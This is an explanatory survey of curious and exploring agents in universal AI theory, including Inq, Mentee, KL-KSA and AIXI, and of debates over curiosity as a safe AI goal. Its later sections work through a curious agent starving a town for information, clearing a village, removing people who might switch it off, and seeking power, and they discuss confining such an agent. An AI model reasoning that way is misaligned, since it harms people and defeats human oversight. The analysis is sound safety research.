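Inq draws again at every step instead of committing to a whole expedition, so it completes a long one only if the same expedition comes up many times in a row.

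| Length of expedition | Highest chance per step | Highest chance that the draws complete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | about 4 × 10^(−31) |

This makes strong optimality possible, even though it looks wasteful. If an agent committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely many times.

1. Suppose that m-step expeditions promising at least ε bits kept turning up for ever. Inq would take each step of such an expedition with at least some fixed probability δ, and would complete it with probability at least δ^m. Each occasion would then bring at least εδ^m bits in expectation.
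2. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent can't expect to gain infinitely many bits. Such expeditions therefore turn up only finitely often, and the chance of exploring goes to zero.
3. Once even the best expeditions promise almost nothing, the agent's predictions are nearly right for every plan of length m.
4. If the horizon doesn't keep growing, some fixed m covers nearly all of the weight. A reward-maximizing policy based on nearly correct predictions is nearly optimal, and Inq now follows one with a probability close to 1 throughout the horizon.

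Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable agent can be, even if it acts at random.

### Inq in the maze

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq with the same software as Aslanides, in mazes of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles. One tile gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each visit. They compared Inq, with η = 1, against BayesExp and Thompson sampling over 50 runs, again with 600 simulations per step, plans of six steps and γ = 0.99. With plans that short, Inq explores on at most 6/7 of its steps.

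In the small maze the three agents did about equally well. In the large one, Inq again did about as well as BayesExp, but it beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it often draws a hypothesis in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. Its planner then finds no reward within reach and the agent wanders at random, whereas the two information-seekers always have a reason to visit new tiles.

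The results were published as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Catt (2022), who ran the experiments, writes in his thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Inq can outperform the other known asymptotically optimal agents. His plots support this only against Thompson sampling in the large maze. The mazes also can't show the advantage proved in the theorem, because strong and weak optimality differ only in the long run and the agent has nothing left to discover once it knows where the dispenser is.

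### Trying everything

None of these mazes contained a trap. Much research on reinforcement learning rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal.

They require that the agent's value in the true environment not approach 1, the maximum, and they call this condition No Heaven. The agent may receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't end up receiving almost nothing else. Without this condition, an agent with nearly perfect rewards could stop exploring, since no other environment could offer it anything better.

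The main step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Under this lemma, if a recognizable situation occurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent will carry out each computable plan from that situation infinitely often, even a plan such as walking ten steps to a cliff and jumping. The lemma's proof uses the late-prize argument again.

1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only five times in its whole life. Consider a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until somebody completes the plan for the sixth time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
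2. The twin is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it. Since the agent never makes the sixth attempt, it sees exactly the same things in both environments and acts the same in both.
3. If the agent is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan, a value of 1 is infinitely often available in the twin. By No Heaven, the agent's own value stays away from 1. Its shortfall therefore doesn't go to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.
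4. That covers the last action of the plan. Induction covers the rest, because an agent that carries out the first nine actions infinitely often must also add the tenth infinitely often.

Suppose that each attempt at the plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is then at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%. The agent keeps trying, so it is eventually destroyed with probability 1 unless it loses the opportunity to try. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer get itself destroyed. They compare this with psychiatric hospitals, whose staff know that patients can use even a pen to harm themselves.

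A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities must take up a positive share of the agent's time. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

### How much the theorem shows

The theorem concludes that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so Cohen and colleagues don't have to define destruction, which is hard to do without excluding cases such as an agent that copies itself to another machine first. They say that a person could, in principle, judge whether each history counts as destruction. The theorem also implies that the agent would bring about every good event within its reach if it lived long enough.

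An agent can count as "incapacitated" without becoming less capable. An event is accessible only if the agent keeps getting chances to cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. If an agent builds ever better armour, so that the risk in its nth dangerous experiment is only 1/n², its destruction becomes inaccessible by this definition, although the agent may be more capable than ever. Catt's summary in his thesis abstract, that the agent "essentially" dies, leaves out such cases. Cohen and colleagues would presumably answer that a real agent that can no longer do anything fatal has usually lost much of its power, which is plausible for people but less obvious for machines.

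The theorem also gives no time frame. Inq might need 10^30 opportunities to complete a ten-step plan through its own random draws. It could run into a one-step danger much sooner, because it can take the most informative single action with probability 1/2 at every step.

The result makes AIXI look better. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable when tests may be fatal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

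### Exploring under a mentor

Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. When it isn't exploring, it maximizes expected reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, such as a person or an older and trusted program, and watches. The probability of handing over resembles Inq's. For each length m and starting point it is

1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · G },

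where G now stands for what Mentee expects to learn from m steps of the mentor's behavior, about the environment and about the mentor's own policy. Mentee therefore needs a prior over mentors as well as over environments, and the true mentor must be on the list.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee's horizon doesn't keep growing, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The proof resembles the one for Inq. Since the total information is finite, Mentee eventually predicts correctly what would follow if the mentor took over, and it would notice if its own plan were worse.

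The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to do whatever they are worried about. Cohen and colleagues prefer to have a person veto dangerous actions where that works, because it would interfere less. They think it often won't work, because a mentor who would never carry out some complicated and dangerous series of actions may still fail to recognize the danger when someone else does.

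Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 maze in which each tile held a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, while a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, with 1,200 simulations per step, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps (± 2.5). The other agents explored until they fell into traps, even though their prior gave each unexplored tile a one in four chance of being a trap.

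Mentee can still enter a trap while maximizing reward if it has generalized badly from what it has seen. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a stricter agent, which takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. She proved that its total loss compared with the best policy is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Her proof assumes a world with finitely many states that the agent can observe. In a universal setting, the agent may never see the same state twice, in which case the rule would forbid every action.

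### A door that may be a trap

The incapacitation theorem concerns agents with a guarantee about reward, so it doesn't apply to KL-KSA. The closest question for a knowledge-seeker is how it treats an experiment that may be its last. The following example doesn't come from the literature.

Suppose a door is a trap with probability 1/2. Opening it tells the agent whether it is a trap, which is worth 1 bit. If it is, the agent learns nothing more. Otherwise, the agent can learn 4 new bits behind the door and come back. The rest of the world holds 10 bits.

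- If the agent opens the door first, it ends up with 1 bit or with 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 bits. The average is 8.
- If it never opens the door, it gets 10.
- If it opens the door last, it gets 10 + 1 + ½ · 4 = 13.

So a patient knowledge-seeker goes through the door last. Waiting doesn't change its 1/2 chance of being trapped, but by then being trapped takes away nothing it values.

How patient the agent must be to wait depends on how fast it can learn elsewhere. If the rest of the world yields one bit per step and the door reveals everything behind it at once, the agent waits when γ is above 0.8 and goes through the door immediately when γ is lower. If the world kept yielding information at a constant rate above about 0.06 bits per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would postpone the door forever. But an agent whose prior has finite entropy cannot keep learning at a constant rate, so the rate eventually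 falls below any positive threshold.

Better odds of a trap make the door less attractive without making it repellent.

| Chance that the door is a trap | Bits from opening it | Door first | Door never | Door last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 10 | 10.12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a trap whose outcome it already knows, so the trap never attracts it. But once the agent has learned everything else, it has no reason to avoid the trap, and its rule for breaking ties may lead it in.

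Inq handles the door much worse. On a one-step expedition, it takes the action with the most expected information from the next observation, which is 3 bits for the door and 1 bit for anything else. With η = 1, Inq has at least a 50% chance of opening the door at each step, and at least a 93.75% chance of opening it within four steps. A one-step expedition ignores both the reward and the 10 bits that the agent may lose afterwards.

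The proof in the section on noisy worlds shows that the information KL-KSA expects to gain from every available policy goes to zero. The agent therefore can't keep expecting 3 bits from opening a door forever. It must open the door, lose access to it, or find out in some other way what is behind it, perhaps by watching a mouse run through. An asymptotically optimal reward-seeker doesn't have the last option, because it must keep jumping off the cliff to remain asymptotically optimal, however good its evidence that the cliff is deadly.

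A knowledge-seeker using the universal prior may or may not keep jumping, because the prior never quite rules out that the next jump will be different. The gain from another jump shrinks as evidence accumulates, but so do the gains from other actions. Which shrinks faster depends on the details of the prior, and there seems to be no proof either way.

### Death as missing probability

In the door example, the agent sees that it is trapped. A dead agent sees nothing, which Martin and colleagues model with the probability missing from AIXI's mixture. They read the shortfall after history h and action a,

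L(ha) = 1 − Σ ξ(o | ha), summed over all observations o,

as the agent's estimate of the chance that the action kills it. A policy chooses actions on the basis of observations, so if no observation arrives, nothing further happens.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-seeker behaves exactly as if death were a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. The designer does not choose this zero. As a result, subtracting a constant from every reward can change what the agent does, which it would not in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent must choose between a job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and certain death. It takes the job. If the designer subtracts 1 from all rewards, the job gives −0.5 and death still counts as 0, so the agent kills itself. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy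 itself once it was competent enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous.

AIXI also becomes overconfident about its survival. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky environment that kills it with probability 10% at each step and to an otherwise identical safe one. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe environment. After 20 steps, the weight of the risky environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if that environment is the true one. Only death could correct the mistake, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes. It can still expect that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped, because it has no evidence about jumping.

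These results partly carry over to knowledge-seekers. Information gain is never negative, so for KL-KSA, as for a reward-seeker with rewards between 0 and 1, death is never better than living on. If the door kills instead of trapping, the agent can't collect the bit for learning that it was deadly. Opening the door is then worth ½ · 5 = 2.5 bits, so the agent still opens it, and expects 7.5 bits in total if it does so first and 12.5 if it does so last. The overconfidence is probably worse than AIXI's, since a knowledge-seeker runs more dangerous experiments, and each one it survives makes the next look safer.

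All this depends on interpreting missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that interpretation, since they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in an endless calculation, without any threat to the agent. They suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and judges each policy by the worst case.

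The two readings can lead to opposite choices, as in an example that Wyeth and Hutter use for another purpose. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment falls silent before paying. The weights of successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, and the agent prefers action 1. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because the environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, because death is then worth the same as the worst possible future.

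Square-KSA is suicidal if silence means death and death counts as 0. If silence means ignorance, the worst outcome is learning nothing more, which the agent has no reason to seek. KL-KSA behaves in much the same way under both readings of silence, since its worst future is also one without further gains.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. Leike's treatment of knowledge-seekers already rescales them, to keep Shannon-KSA from choosing useless actions. For the agent at the door, rescaling would be reckless if silence did mean death. The agent would ignore the half of its hypotheses that fall silent and expect 5 bits from opening the door, then the other 10. It would expect 15 bits whether it opened the door first or last, and with any discounting it would open it first.

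## Curiosity proposed as a safe final goal for AI (2011 to 2026)

The dangerous experiments discussed so far put only the agent itself at risk, but an agent in the real world would also run experiments that affect people. Its inventors thought it belonged there. In 2011 Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" to implement an artificial general intelligence.

Ring and Orseau consider the knowledge-seeking agent "best suited" to an environment that offers many ways to deceive oneself. They argue only that it does what its definition says. Their other agents use the delusion box, after which those agents' scores no longer depend on the world, while the knowledge-seeker goes on dealing with the world as it is. They don't claim that the knowledge-seeker would be safe or discuss how its investigations would affect anyone else.

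### The case for curiosity as a final goal

An agent has terminal curiosity if it values knowledge for its own sake, and instrumental curiosity if it values knowledge for what it helps to achieve. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* makes a similar distinction. Most people want the truth because it lets them make useful predictions, but a child who loves dinosaurs has some other reason to learn about them. Like the child, the knowledge-seeking agent has terminal curiosity.

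Most of the case for terminal curiosity comes from the results about the delusion box. A reward-seeker that learns how to control its reward signal has a reason to seize the signal and keep everybody else away from it. A knowledge-seeker has no such reason, because it learns nothing from input it wrote itself, at least while its memory is intact and it can predict its own programs' output. Ring and Orseau add that the other agents they consider care only about some inner value, whereas the knowledge-seeker takes an interest in every part of its environment. A designer therefore doesn't have to list the parts that matter.

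Ring and Orseau also note that the knowledge-seeker has no limitless source of utility. A reward-seeker with a delusion box, by contrast, can collect full reward at every step for as long as it survives, so it always has a reason to protect itself. Intuitively, this makes the knowledge-seeker sound less dangerous.

### "Much more interesting than not humanity"

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose curious learners of the 1990s are described in the background section, went further and argued that a curious AI would be fond of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell his argument in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Schmidhuber wanted AI's single overriding goal to be finding simple explanations for everything it has observed. Science looks for simple explanations, and people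 often find simplicity beautiful in art. Since people produce science and art, he expected such an AI to treat them as natural allies.

Schmidhuber repeated the optimistic conclusion in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). But in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilization they came from, then lose interest once they understand it, as anybody does. He thinks their most interesting sources of information in the long run will be other AIs.

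Elon Musk made the best-known version of this proposal when he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, saying that a "maximally curious" AI was probably the safest kind. Fortune (2023) reported his argument that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity. He also argued against simply programming an AI to be moral, because somebody would then have to decide whose morality to use.

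Musk gave a longer version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that understanding the universe, which is xAI's mission, requires being curious and existing, so an AI that shared the mission would want intelligence to spread. It would also preserve humanity to see how it develops. Destroying people, he said, would free enough material for only a tiny number of additional robots, all alike, and would lose the information that humanity holds. He didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and he granted that his predictions were "only probabilities".

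Musk's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people also try to understand the universe, yet they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have at least set up protected zones for them. Patel also asked why an AI should prefer humans to the more interesting things it could make out of the same atoms, and pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists were rigorous about physics while serving terrible governments.

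xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and has kept the mission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, reports that SpaceX names understanding the "true nature of the universe" among its aims, and a translated copy of the company's filing on ChainCatcher describes xAI's language model Grok as truth-seeking. Musk himself has sounded less certain about where this leads. At the launch of Grok 4 he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. In October 2026 he suggested that humanity could count as a success if it served as the "biological bootloader" of machine intelligence, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine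 Intelligence* (2026) relates. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

By December 2026 Musk also wanted to build American values of freedom into AI, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). He acknowledged that these values are not shared worldwide. Building them in gives up the advantage he had claimed for curiosity in 2023, which was that the designer doesn't have to choose anybody's values.

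None of this describes a knowledge-seeking agent in the formal sense. When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truth-seeking, Musk talked about correct statements, consistent axioms, testing designs against physics, and tools for tracing errors inside the model. A system could satisfy all of that without being curious, so the theorems about KL-KSA don't apply to Grok, and Grok's behavior doesn't test them. But Musk's argument about people is supposed to hold for any sufficiently curious AI, and KL-KSA is the most precisely defined example of one.

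### Fruit flies, control groups and hidden seeds

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk the same month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's affection for curiosity and unease about programming one culture's morality into an AI, but he argues that nobody could build a maximally curious AI and that it would be bad if somebody did.

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. He argues that its interest in flourishing would also wear off. Scientists have built colonies of happy rats, observed them, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI also wouldn't need a whole society to study people. It could dissect a few thousand,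 work out the principles and simulate the rest. After a thousand years, it might find some invented species more interesting than humans.

In "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

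Yudkowsky had made a related point to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. An AI that wants simple explanations could build devices that generate complicated data from a short hidden seed. Revealing the seed would suddenly give the puzzling data a simple explanation. Such devices could satisfy the AI thousands or millions of times more often than human science and art, so it would have no need for humans.

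Alexander also objects that developers can train an AI by rewarding behavior that looks curious, but many different goals produce such behavior. For example, an AI might end up wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system. While it is weak, it explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons. Once it is powerful, it may destroy the solar system, because then there would be no atoms whose positions it doesn't know. An AI that is curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated. An AI that judges complexity by a formal measure might prefer random noise to people.

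Yudkowsky and Soares think that Grok has already shown how badly such plans go wrong. In 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that xAI could not steer its model precisely, but it is little evidence about curiosity, since the instruction concerned which claims to make, not what to find out.

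Alexander also worries that people can order an obedient AI to be curious and later order it to stop, but can't take curiosity back once they have built it in as the final goal. The formal theory supports him, since the realistic agents of Everitt et al. resist correction.

### Objections that miss KL-KSA

Some of Alexander's examples don't apply to KL-KSA, which was defined so that it has no lasting interest in random noise. But the 2011 agent, Shannon-KSA, would prefer a screen of static to any human being.

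KL-KSA gains from observations that change its beliefs, so it wouldn't empty the solar system in order to know everything about it. Burning an unread library, for example, doesn't reveal what was in the books. An AI that destroys things to make them predictable is closer to Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker.

The ideal agent would gain little from Yudkowsky's devices either. Suppose a device turns a seed of 100 binary digits into a million digits of output. If the agent chose the seed, it already knows the output and gains nothing. If a coin chose the seed, KL-KSA gains nothing where it treats the tosses as chance and at most 100 bits where it treats the seed as an unknown fact. If its prior has finite entropy, it can't expect such gains to go on forever. Yudkowsky was criticizing the kind of goal where an agent scores itself by how much shorter it can make its records, and that agent would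 count almost a million bits per device. A knowledge-seeker on a real computer is vulnerable too, for the same reason that it may prefer printing digits of π to observing the outside world.

Simulated people have no value to the ideal KL-KSA, because it can foresee the output of any simulation it writes. This doesn't help real people, though, because once the agent has learned the principles by which they behave, it needs neither them nor a simulation of them.

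### What people are worth to KL-KSA

The utility function of KL-KSA doesn't mention people, so any value they have to the agent comes from the information it can get through them. That value is V − V₀, where V is the information the agent expects from its best plan and V₀ is what it would expect from its best plan if the people were gone.

That number may be large at first. A newly built agent knows little about people, and eight billion individuals with their own histories may hold many bits. People can also help it learn by building telescopes or running its power supply. Musk's remark about identical robots also holds for KL-KSA, because a second copy of a robot the agent already understands gives it 0 bits.

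A knowledge-seeking agent has reason to investigate a person who holds information, and it doesn't distinguish harmless investigations from cruel ones. Suppose it considers it equally likely that famine would make the people of a town turn on each other and that it wouldn't. Both hypotheses predict the same behavior while the town is well fed, so watching it yields 0 bits. Starving it yields 1 bit, so the agent starves it. If the agent had only ever seen starving towns, it would have the same reason to feed one. In either case, it has no reason to repeat the experiment. This follows from the agent's definition, but whether the most informative experiments on real people would be harmful is an empirical question. Human researchers have learned a lot by asking and watching, which suggests that many would not be.

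Being hard to predict doesn't protect people, because KL-KSA gains nothing from choices it regards as coin tosses. Whether it regards them that way depends partly on its prior. If a man chooses unpredictably between tea and coffee every morning, the agent may value watching him at 0 bits or 1 bit a day, and no experiment can correct that value. A designer who picks curiosity to avoid deciding whose values count still decides, through the prior, how much the agent values people's choices.

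Under the conditions of the convergence proof in the section on noisy worlds, V goes to zero in the long run. People can't be worth more than V, because V₀ can't be negative, so their worth goes to zero too. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. It could take an afternoon, or longer than the human species would have lasted anyway.

How the agent treats people who no longer interest it must be inferred, because that depends on what else it could do with their land and materials. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 can watch a village, which yields 1 bit at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. It could instead clear the village and put an instrument on the site, which would yield 0.1 bits per step for 200 steps, or about 8.7 bits after discounting. Each step of delay therefore loses about 0.087 bits. The agent watches for four steps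 and then clears the village, because a fifth step of watching would yield only 0.0625 bits.

Musk would presumably reply that there is plenty of empty land, which does help. Suppose an equally good site lies one step away, where the agent could use the instrument while it kept watching the village. It then spares the village as long as everything it could still learn from the village is worth more than 0.087 bits, which is true for the first five steps. People are safe while the information they still hold outweighs the advantage of removing them, however small that advantage is. In a universe with a lot of spare matter the advantage may well be tiny, but the information people still hold also becomes tiny in the long run.

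People may also threaten the agent's learning. Suppose it expects to learn 10 bits elsewhere and thinks there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Leaving them alone then lowers its expected gain by 2 bits, so if it could learn only 1 bit from them, removing the threat is the better plan. As with the locked door in the section on self-modification, the agent protects itself because it needs to be intact to learn. Musk's premise that one has to exist in order to understand the universe applies to KL-KSA only in this sense. The agent counts only changes in its own beliefs, so it places no value on other minds' understanding and has no reason to spread intelligence except to obtain new observations.

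### A goal that can be used up

By the same theorem, a curious agent eventually has almost nothing left to gain, but this doesn't make it harmless. KL-KSA is an exact maximizer, so it takes the best available plan however small the gain. If all the numbers in the village example were a billion times smaller, it would clear the village at exactly the same step.

Running out of things to learn makes an agent less active only if something besides learning counts in its decisions. If acting carried a penalty equivalent to 0.001 bits per step, the agent would stop once no plan offered more than that. BayesExp, which has a threshold for exploring, works roughly like this, but below the threshold it maximizes reward, and whether that is safe depends on the reward. Hibbard suggested using knowledge-seeking during training and switching to another utility function afterwards, which also makes safety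 depend on the second goal.

If nothing is left to learn, every plan has the value 0 and the definition no longer determines what the agent does. Under Ring and Orseau's rule of breaking ties alphabetically, an agent choosing between "demolish the city" and "leave the city alone" would demolish the city. An approximate agent reaches this point earlier, as soon as its best plan is worth less than its margin of error ε. A designer could add a sensible rule, such as doing nothing, but would then have to define "doing nothing" for a machine that may by then be running the power grid.

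The agent may also take a very long time to reach certainty. Before it has observed anything, an agent whose prior has an entropy of 10 bits expects to gain 10 bits in total. But if the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−1,000,000), reaching certainty means gaining a million bits. In a complicated world, the agent could keep seeking information for much longer than it initially expected.

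### Curiosity and control

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a truth-seeking AI would compete with people for resources. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, arguing that an agent can seek power as a direct result of curiosity. In earlier accounts, such as that of Turner and colleagues, an agent seeks power to secure later reward. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity can seek power in this way.

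Their argument relies on empowerment, a measure of control defined as the largest number of bits that an agent's actions can convey to its own future observations. Empowerment is high where the agent can bring about many outcomes that it can tell apart. KL-KSA's utility is also measured in bits, but it counts the bits that observations convey about the environment. The two quantities can differ completely, as three rooms illustrate.

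| Room | Empowerment for one step, by the agent's beliefs | Expected information gain from one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight buttons light eight different lamps, and the agent knows the wiring | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Eight buttons light eight different lamps, and the agent doesn't know the wiring | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| One of eight equally likely films plays, whatever the agent does | 0 bits | 3 bits |

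An empowerment-seeker most prefers a room where it has a lot of control, even if it has nothing left to learn there, and could stay in it forever. KL-KSA places no value on such a room. Over a single step, it values watching a film at the cinema as much as pressing buttons whose effects it doesn't know. Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between a region where it has many possible actions and partial knowledge and one where it has fewer actions and less information. They say an empowerment-seeker prefers the first. KL-KSA might too, but because of what it doesn't know there, not because of the control. Their equation of empowerment maximization with "curiosity-driven exploration" therefore fails for KL-KSA.

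Their own agent has a problem too. It is a version of Self-AIXI, a reward-seeker that predicts its own behavior from a mixture of possible policies. Their formula for empowerment combines the number of bits that the actions convey with a penalty for the gap between this mixture and the optimal policy. The gap closes as the agent learns, and they conclude that empowerment then reaches its maximum. But closing the gap removes only the penalty, and the actions may still convey zero bits. For example, if a locked cell gives a reward of 1 at every step and the open world gives 0.5, a reward-seeker that knows this walks into the cell and has no control over anything from then on. They also assume that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in every environment to which its prior gives positive weight, which Orseau disproved in 2010. They describe their results as conceptual and report no experiments.

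A knowledge-seeker values power as a means to knowledge. If one situation allows the agent to do everything it could do in another, and more, its best plan in the first is worth at least as much as its best plan in the other. This is a trivial theorem, and it covers money, machines, intact code and freedom from interference. The agent strictly prefers the extra options only if they lead to experiments worth making, but then it may want a great deal, since many experiments require a lot of resources. Learning in turn gives the agent control. In the second room, the agent starts with no idea which button lights which lamp. Learning the wiring takes seven presses and is worth about 15 bits in total. The agent can then light any lamp it likes, but it no longer has any interest in doing so.

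The agent will also give up power for information, unlike an agent that wanted power for its own sake. KL-KSA eventually enters the room that locks behind it if there are three unknown digits inside, and the 2011 agent lets itself be turned into a simpleton if a simpleton would see more. People hoping to control a knowledge-seeker could try to exploit this by offering it a sealed laboratory full of things to study. It would go in willingly if it expected to learn more there than outside, but keeping it there would require either a lock it couldn't open or an endless supply of new questions.
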